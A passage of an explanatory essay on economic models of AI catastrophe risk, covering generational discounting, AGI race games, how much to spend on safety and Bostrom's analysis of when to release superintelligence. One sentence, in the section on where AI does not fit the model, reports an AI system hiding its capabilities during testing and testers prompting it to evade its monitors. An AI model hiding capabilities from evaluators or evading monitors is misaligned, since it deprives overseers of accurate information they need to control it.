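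With these figures, selfish cohorts agree with the planner only if δ is between about 0.81 and 0.91. If a period lasts thirty years, that is a discount rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.7% a year. If a period is one year, as it might be for deployment cohorts, the rate must be between 10% and 23%. So the agreement is delicate, as Pitsuwan points out. He also warns that the model is too simple to provide numbers for policy.

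### Giving the old a vote

So far only the young have decided, and they ignore harm to the old. Pitsuwan proves that giving the old an equal say always leads to too little use. In the example, the possible thresholds drop to between 0.103 and 0.137, far below the planner's 0.286. An equal vote makes the young take account of the harm to the old, but neither group gives any weight to what later cohorts would learn.

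Giving the old a minority share of power can help when cohorts would otherwise take too much risk. At δ = 0.7, giving the young about 69% of the power and the old 31% makes the planner's threshold of 0.173 attainable. When cohorts are already too cautious, giving the old any power makes the problem worse.

In this model the young want to take more risk than the old, whereas in models of public debt and climate change the old usually gain from decisions that later burden the young. Pitsuwan argues that people past their careers care less about profits from new technology. This is doubtful for AI, because the old might be the most eager to use it if it seemed likely to cure diseases of old age. Extra votes for them would then increase the risk.

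### Damage that never ends

If a catastrophe does permanent damage, selfish cohorts become more careful, because those who cause it when young would still suffer from it in old age. With δ at 0.9, the cohort that causes the catastrophe counts a loss of 1.9 units. The planner counts 20, because the catastrophe doesn't cause extinction and two cohorts are alive to suffer in every later period. The possible thresholds for selfish cohorts fall to between 0.108 and 0.145, but the planner's falls further, to 0.034. At *p* = 0.1, every cohort would go ahead with a technology that the planner would forbid.

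This result is probably the most important one for AI. The argument that cohorts may be too cautious depends on quick recovery from catastrophes. If the harm lasts, cohorts in this example take too much risk at every threshold they could settle on. Trial and error also becomes a poor way to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all theory about how machines learn assumes no single mistake does too much harm. It proposes that an AI agent ask for help instead, but a whole cohort facing a new technology can't easily do that.

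### Where AI does not fit the model

The model treats every quiet period as good evidence, which is often wrong for AI. Some faults take time to show, and an AI system may hide what it can do during a test, as OpenAI's testers found when they told Astra to evade its monitors. If a bad technology's catastrophes become visible within the period only half the time, *p* should be 0.258 after two quiet periods instead of 0.215. A cohort that used the lower figure would go ahead when it should refuse. Deployment cohorts also each use a different system, so two safe years with one AI system are weaker evidence about its successor than two safe years with a reactor design would be about another reactor of the same design.

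The hazard rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 as systems become more capable, a cohort that looks only at its own period should use the technology only if *p* is below 0.167, so two clean trials that lowered *p* to 0.215 would no longer be enough. Better safeguards could instead lower λ. Pitsuwan explores a changing hazard only in a two-cohort version. If the danger is about to grow, the first cohort may use the technology on a small scale, so that the second is not encouraged by its success to use it too.

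Finally, cohorts in the model can learn only by using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, in which people may learn something as time passes even if nobody expands the technology's use. If research could provide the same information as the two risky trials, the first two cohorts would each give up a benefit of 0.05 and avoid the 10.8% chance of catastrophe. Later cohorts could then learn even if the first cohort refused to use the technology. But some side effects appear only after both wide use and enough time, so neither kind of learning is sufficient alone.

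Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that gains more from a technology than society does, or suffers less from its harms, and cannot reverse its expansion. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best protection against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. The speed limit is also the only policy that both gives this protection and never leaves the regulator wanting to replace it later, at least if there are finitely many levels of the technology. This makes it attractive as a rule for later cohorts to inherit, although the proof assumes that the regulator's aims never change.

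### Rivals in the same cohort

Pitsuwan's cohorts each decide as one, but AI companies and governments compete. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that can do all human intellectual work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value *V*. Otherwise both rivals lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

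leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

A rival prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the rival deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. For example, if π is 90%, *I* is 9 and *D* is 900, each rival will deploy once the system is worth more than 10, but it can expect a loss unless the system is worth at least 110. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". At a value of 50, the leader can expect to lose 54 and the follower 90, so both want to lead, although neither would lose anything if neither deployed. Doubling *D* to 1,800 raises the top of the region to 210, but rivals still deploy above 10.

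Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster that most people survive, would not slow the race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs. In Pitsuwan's model, by contrast, one catastrophe stops all further use. The results differ because Pitsuwan's cohort decides as one and can end the danger by stopping, while each rival in Tan's model expects the other to deploy anyway. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that holding back does not reduce the risk. His result does not depend on impatience, though a risk of extinction may also make people more impatient.

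Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that holding back is useless. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a state that paused is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part. Once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, pausing is the better choice for a state if the other pauses. At about 8.9 times, pausing is better even if the other races. Between those figures, the outcome depends on whether the two states trust each other to pause.

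This model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, which is hard to reconcile with halting development. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Still, the model shows that Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival's deployment is inevitable and equally dangerous.

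### What happens when rivals disagree about the risk

Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but Tan considers a rival that thinks its own system is safer than the other's. His equation also covers other beliefs if π is allowed to differ between deploying and holding back. The trigger is then

[*I* + *D* × (π if it holds back − π if it deploys)] / (π if it deploys).

With *I* still at 9, a rival deploys once the system's value exceeds the trigger in the last two columns:

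| What the rival believes | Chance of safety if it deploys | Chance of safety if it holds back | Trigger if *D* = 900 | Trigger if *D* = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same whoever deploys | 90% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| The risk is the same, but much larger | 50% | 50% | 18 | 18 |
| Its own system is slightly safer | 90% | 89.5% | 5 | 0 |
| The other system will be slightly safer | 90% | 92% | 30 | 50 |
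| Nobody else will deploy | 90% | 100% | 110 | 210 |

The result holds if rivals disagree only about how dangerous AGI is. In the first two rows *D* still cancels, and the optimist has the lower trigger and moves first. The result fails if a rival thinks the danger depends on who deploys. If it believes its own deployment is half a percentage point less risky, its trigger halves, and a larger catastrophe makes it hurry more. Tan finds this belief in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. If two rivals each believe their own system is safer, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

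In the fourth row, by contrast, a rival waits longer as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because it trusts the other's safety work more than its own or expects the other to use the extra time for more testing. So evidence about which rival's work is safer could slow a race when evidence about the size of the danger would have no effect or speed it up.

The number of competitors also affects how much risk firms take. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model also shows that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

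All these rivals belong to one cohort. Even the planner in Tan's model counts only the two competitors' losses, and in the example would wait until the system was worth 210. Counting each additional party that would lose 900 in a catastrophe and gain nothing from success, such as a later cohort, would raise that threshold by 100. The rivals themselves would still wait only until the system was worth 10.

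## How much would people alive today spend on safety for their own sake?

In the five-cohort example, the most that the first cohort would give up for its own sake was far less than the measure was worth to all five. Economists have tried to estimate where that selfish limit lies in a real economy, starting from the value of a statistical life. This is the sum a society pays for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. US agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

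If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares this with Covid-19 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones takes this as a sign that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

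### Consumption against safety

Jones had earlier studied how much risk faster growth could justify. Here he assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his model, a typical person has an income *y* for a period of about ten years. They spend *x* on safety and consume the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period there is a one-off chance *R*(*x*) that everyone dies, which falls as safety spending rises. Survivors go on to enjoy the welfare *V* of the rest of their lives. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

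*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − *R*(*x*)] δ*V*.

Here *u* is the welfare from consumption and δ is the discount factor for one period. At the best *x*, one more dollar does as much good in either use, so

*u*′(*c*) = −*R*′(*x*) δ*V*.

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by *x* and rearranging gives a simpler rule:

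safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

Jones first puts cautious figures into this rule. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The result is

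0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Even with such weak returns, people would want to spend almost 2% of their income on safety, without giving any weight to later generations.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

For a fuller estimate, Jones has to say how quickly money reduces the risk. His baseline starts with a 1% risk and assumes that spending can remove half of it. One full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would halve what was left. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

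| Assumption | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
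| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the last row, Jones adds one generation as large as the present one. He values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the amount at stake triples. The budget nearly doubles, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%, because the smaller budget already covers the cheapest reductions and spending cannot bring the risk below 0.5%. In this example, a selfish cohort achieves about three quarters of the risk reduction it would if it also cared about the next generation.

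Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the value of each assumption at random from a range. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Counting one future generation as well raised the average to 18.4% and lowered the share of runs with no spending to 15%.

These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones's published version, in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), also concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. It places the danger in "the next decade or two" rather than only the next decade.

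### Why so much depends on effectiveness

In Jones's model, the best budget is zero if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this test by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety work were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

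The best budget rises abruptly as safety spending becomes more effective. With the other parameters at their baseline values, it is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, and 7.2% of GDP if that spending would remove 20%. Beyond some level of effectiveness, the best budget falls again because less money is enough.

Effectiveness also accounts for the whole gap between the 1.8% lower bound and the 15.8% baseline. At the baseline optimum, the three factors multiplied in Jones's rule are roughly 0.275 for effectiveness, 0.67% for risk and 103 for the value of life. The risk and the value of life are both smaller than in the lower bound, but effectiveness is more than 27 times as large. No country has spent even 1% of its GDP on AI safety, and nobody has measured how effective such spending would be. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would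 remove somewhere from 0% to 99% of the risk, with every value equally likely.

The simulations therefore give little evidence about how likely spending is to be wasted. The one in three runs with a budget of zero also don't justify spending nothing, because a government doesn't know which run describes the real world and must choose one budget for all of them. Averaged over Jones's ranges, the first dollar per person is worth about six dollars in expected benefits, so a government that accepted the ranges would spend something. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

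In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the effectiveness figure and doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI or how fast they do it. Slowing development would deprive people of some of AI's benefits, and Jones's budget doesn't count that loss. Lashkari adds that the Covid comparison is imperfect because the deaths and the cost of avoiding them were much clearer than they are for AI.

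He is also wary of surveys in which AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction, since the answers depend on how the questions are framed. This objection weakens Jones's result less, because Jones assumes a 1% risk, while the median answers in the survey he cites were 5% or 10%. With Jones's other baseline values, some spending is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about 0.24%.

### A planner who may refuse the technology

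Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows safely by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over the main decisions and growth could reach 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies immediately. The planner should go ahead if *p* is below

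1 − (welfare without the AI / welfare with the AI if all goes well).

In their baseline, which sets relative risk aversion at 1.5, this threshold is 0.28%. The threshold depends heavily on relative risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction, and at 2 only about 0.001%. When relative risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, so very fast growth adds little for people already near it.

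How near people already are to the ceiling matters just as much. The published thresholds imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life has no value in the model. That puts people within half a percent of the ceiling before the AI arrives, and makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Lashkari puts the usual figure at about 6. With that figure and a risk aversion of 1.5, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 16%. The 0.28% threshold is therefore much less certain than its precision suggests.

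Jones's model also differs from Growiec and Prettner's in that it takes the arrival of AI as given, assumes that spending can reduce the risk, and leaves AI's benefits out of the baseline. It covers only the remaining life of people now about 40, whereas Growiec and Prettner add up welfare for ever, at a discount rate of 3% a year. Their planner therefore doesn't act only for the first cohort, although later losses count for less. If extinction would come fifty years after the AI takes over, the planner accepts a risk of up to 1.2%, more than four times the risk it accepts when extinction would be immediate. Discounting explains nearly all of the difference.

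Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely if nobody could stop the AI. With risk aversion at 1, it would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, not a recommended budget, because the model doesn't include how much safety money can buy.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

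Shulman and Thornley want governments to treat catastrophes as they already treat road accidents and pollution, by funding any measure whose benefits exceed its costs. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost the US government less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as at least 5 billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points. On deliberately cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans are:

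| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected deaths avoided among 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 (about 80%) | $517 billion |

The programme is worth its cost to Americans alive today, even if they care about nobody else. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

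As in Jones's model, the effectiveness estimate is the weakest figure. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the programme would fail the cautious test for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley allot only a small part of the budget to AI safety and governance, up to $10 billion, and most of the rest to biological threats. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

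A programme that benefits everyone can still lack supporters. Shulman and Thornley point out that anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Jones's typical person avoids this problem only because everyone in the model spends the same amount at once. He notes that AI companies impose large risks on others, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Countries have a similar problem. If a measure cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the United States would gain only $646 billion from it, but the measure could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

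### What the selfish case leaves out

Concern for later cohorts would justify some measures that fail this test. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge for 10,000 people would save about one in a million of those now alive, but it could determine whether any later cohort exists. They also mention paying researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies, and safety measures that cost too much for the number of present lives they save.

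They nevertheless advise people who care about the far future to ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, refuges would receive $1.65 billion a year. They argue that a government that demanded extreme sacrifices for future people would soon lose voters' support.

They also expect the extra sacrifices to achieve little, because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Either safer research or better monitoring would halve one of these chances, cutting the total risk by half a percentage point. Once one measure is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point. This fits Jones's result that caring about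 another generation nearly doubles the budget but removes only a little more risk. The argument is weaker if the cheap measures do not work against AI, because most of the risk would then remain, and the measures that matter might be too expensive to justify without concern for later cohorts.

### What the world actually spends

Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. Shulman and Thornley say that spending is below $100 million a year, based on Toby Ord's estimate that $10 million to $50 million went to work on existential risk from AI in 2020. Both 2020 estimates predate the release of ChatGPT and are a poor guide to current spending.

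They also cover only work aimed at the most extreme risks, whereas Jones's comparison with Covid counts lost output as spending. By that standard, putting training jobs on hold in August 2026 was also safety spending by OpenAI, although it would not appear in any research budget.

Better figures for safety spending would have to be far higher to close the gap with Jones's results. One percent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, and Lashkari noted in 2025 that all investment in AI came to roughly that share. If worldwide safety spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion a year, it would still be less than 0.02% of US GDP, but it would be five times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI in their programme. They estimated the cost of work that a government could start now, while Jones calculated what people should pay if safety work could use hundreds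 of billions of dollars and still reduce the risk.

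## How long should a release wait, and do old and young people want the same delay?

Making a release safer also takes time. If the release would bring large medical gains, some people who could have benefited will die while the developer waits. Jones's budget leaves out these deaths, but they are central to Bostrom's February 2026 working paper, in which he asks when to release superintelligence if only people already alive count.

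### Where the 97% threshold comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between releasing superintelligence now and never releasing it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the roughly 1,400 years that follow from a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If *x* is the chance that the release kills everyone at once, the release raises life expectancy when

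(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

This calculation assumes that a successful release gives everybody the extra centuries and that nothing else could. It values a person's thousandth year as much as their next one and gives no weight to people not yet born. Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and most of the paper relaxes its initial assumptions.

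The highest risk worth taking falls quickly when these assumptions change. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. It also falls if people value later years less simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 expected years as only about 33, so the highest risk worth taking drops to 44%.

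### What a wait can buy

The choice changes again if safety work makes a later release less dangerous. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the release (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of releasing today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. A person's life expectancy if the release comes after *t* years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

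The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the release. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the release comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to release once the risk is down to 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%. If it removes half the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk is down to 3.4%, which takes only 3.9 years from the same start. If it removes 1% each year, it is best to release immediately even at a 50% risk, because the small gain in safety would not make up for the deaths during the wait. The longest waits are therefore best when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

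Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. In this table each row keeps the assumptions of the row above, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year in the last two columns:

| What the calculation includes | Highest risk at which releasing now beats never releasing | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
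| A 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the release | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than it shrinks the danger of dying soon. A better life after the release makes people more eager to reach it. A risk-averse person would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and Bostrom expects most people would refuse it. He bases the level of risk aversion in his model on health economics studies, but that level is mild. Someone with it would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years, as the model counts them. People who would refuse that bet would want a longer wait than the last row gives.

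### A short pause with the finished system

Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest when they can first study the actual system, and then to slow down as they run into harder problems. In his main scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists and 25% a year over the following 12 months, which together remove nearly half the risk. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

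The best pause usually ends when one of these stages does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The recommended lengths therefore depend heavily on a schedule that Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. The general advice to pause late rests on a weaker assumption, and holds as long as a month of work on the finished system improves safety more than a month of work on its predecessors.

The same reasoning leads Bostrom to favour reaching that point sooner, and his slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work removes 5% of it a year until then. If nobody can speed up development, it is best to release after 11.3 years, at a risk of about 16%. If developers could build the system immediately, it would be best to release after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 26%. People would accept ten extra percentage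 points of risk to avoid a ten-year wait in which 22% of them would die.

The policy works only if hurrying does not undermine the rapid safety progress that is supposed to follow. OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise suggests that some tools may get worse when researchers need them most. The people who hold the system must also be able to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that current leads are a few months, which might cover the first stage of his schedule but not the second. A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that it would become a permanent ban or push the work into military programmes.

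If medicine advanced without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay, so a longer pause could be justified. Suppose the system already exists with an 80% risk, and later safety progress is slow. The best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates. If ordinary medicine had already lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years at half the discount rate. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability. This omission is important because today's AI might help bring about a breakthrough without the final, dangerous release.

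### Releasing on test results

Developers who fix a release date in advance can't act on what they learn while waiting. In the most elaborate version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and that seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its current risk, so it has a 20% chance of passing at 80% risk and a 95% chance at 5% risk. Developers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and release the system once it seems safe enough.

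In the scenario where the system already exists and later progress is slow, the best fixed release date is 3.9 years away. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started at a 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Averaged across all seven possible starting risks, tests lengthen the wait from 3.9 to about five years and lower the risk at release from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is faster, tests shorten the average wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. Tests improve expected welfare in all eight of his scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%, partly because he assumes they are infrequent and rather insensitive.

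The improvement is a form of option value, and it depends on tests that a dangerous system cannot fool. Bostrom points out that testing is also of little use if the people in charge would release the system regardless of the results.

### What each age group would choose

An 80-year-old is much more likely than a 30-year-old to die during a ten-year wait, but so far everyone has had the same 40 years left. A simplified example with invented figures shows how much their preferred delays can differ. Let the release risk *p* start at 20% and fall by about 10% of its current value each year (a rate of *k* = 0.1). Each person has a constant yearly risk of death and cares only about reaching a successful release alive. This is the limiting case of Bostrom's formula in which life after a successful release has no end.

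A person's chance of reaching a successful release is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance that the release goes well. Another year of waiting raises the second factor by a proportion of about *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*) and lowers the first by the person's yearly death risk. Waiting should therefore stop when the two are equal:

*k* × *p*/(1 − *p*) = yearly death risk.

In rich countries, death risks of 0.1%, 1% and 6% a year are roughly those of adults under 40, people in their early sixties and people in their early eighties. The last three columns show each person's chance of reaching a successful release alive:

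| Yearly death risk | Best wait | Release risk by then | Release now | Release after 8 years | Release after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 80% | 84% | 73% |
| 6% | none | 20% | 80% | 56% | 16% |

A 30-year wait raises the youngest person's chance by 16 percentage points and lowers the oldest person's by 64. Anyone whose yearly death risk is above 2.5% wants the release immediately.

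Assuming constant death rates exaggerates the conflict, because young people grow old during a long wait. If each person's death risk doubles every eight years, the best wait falls to about 16 years for the youngest person and 4 years for the person in their early sixties, while the oldest still wants no delay.

The length of the wait also depends on how society makes the decision. If the rates are still constant, and 70% of people have the lowest death risk, 25% the middle one and 5% the highest, a wait of about 16 years would let the most people live to see a successful release. A majority vote would choose 30 years, because most voters are in the youngest group, which has the lowest death risk.

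In Pitsuwan's model, the young want to take more risk than the old because only the young benefit from the technology. Here, a successful release benefits the old at least as much, and they have less time to wait for it. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier release. He warns that these interests may not match what people say they want. A grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, and a young person may want a quicker release for the sake of a dying parent. He guesses that these concerns for others roughly cancel out.

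He also considers how a delay might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, then by the time the planned release date arrives, a new cohort with its own reasons for delay may have replaced the one that chose the date. In the example, this can happen only if conditions change. New young adults with the same 0.1% death risk would release when the release risk reached 1%, as their predecessors had planned. If better medicine had halved their death risk, they would wait about seven more years, until the release risk fell to 0.5%.

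### Which age group is worse off?

A prioritarian gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so the best delay depends on whether that is the young or the old. In the example with 70%, 25% and 5% of people in the three groups, counting each of the oldest people five times would shorten the best wait from 16 years to about 6. Bostrom describes four ways to decide which age group should get the extra weight:

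| What makes a person worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | The old and the ill | Shorter |
| Having had fewer years already | The young | Longer |
| Having fewer years in total | In rich countries, especially people around 80 | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Missing a full life of about seventy years | The young | Much longer |

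Bostrom rejects the second measure, years already lived, with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die of a genetic disease at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let its recipient live to 50. By that measure, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim to the drug, which Bostrom finds implausible. He thinks the claims are equal or the 20-year-old's is stronger.

Counting total years makes the two claims equal, but its effect on the delay is less obvious. People who are now 80 have already survived many early causes of death, but today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has, people around 80 will have the shortest total lives, and giving them extra weight favours an earlier release. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison.

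On the fourth measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, extra years add little value once a person has had about seventy. Extreme longevity then loses most of its appeal, so the benefits of a release are smaller. Young people get extra weight because they haven't yet had their seventy years, and an early release could deprive them of those years. People over seventy have little to lose whether the release comes early or late.

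Bostrom replies that additional years seem less valuable in old age because illness and loneliness often come with them, and superintelligence might remove both. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value more life, but it doesn't settle whether they have as strong a claim to it as somebody who might die at 30. A "fair innings" view, which Bostrom distinguishes from the full cup, can accept that an 80-year-old would benefit from more years but gives priority to people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan, so it could still support a longer delay.

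### Earlier models of the same choice

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, models how long humanity should wait when other dangers threaten it in the meantime. The stopping rule has the same form as in the age example, but it replaces one person's yearly death risk with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the release risk is about 1%, just as the youngest person in the table would. Most adults have a yearly death risk above 0.1%, so for their own sake they would want the release earlier than is best for humanity.

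In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, how long it should run depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

That second result helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so far above the 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's baseline. Their planner would gain mainly consumption, whereas the people in Bostrom's model would gain centuries of life. Bostrom also assumes these people are only mildly averse to risking the years they already expect.

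### Objections to the calculation

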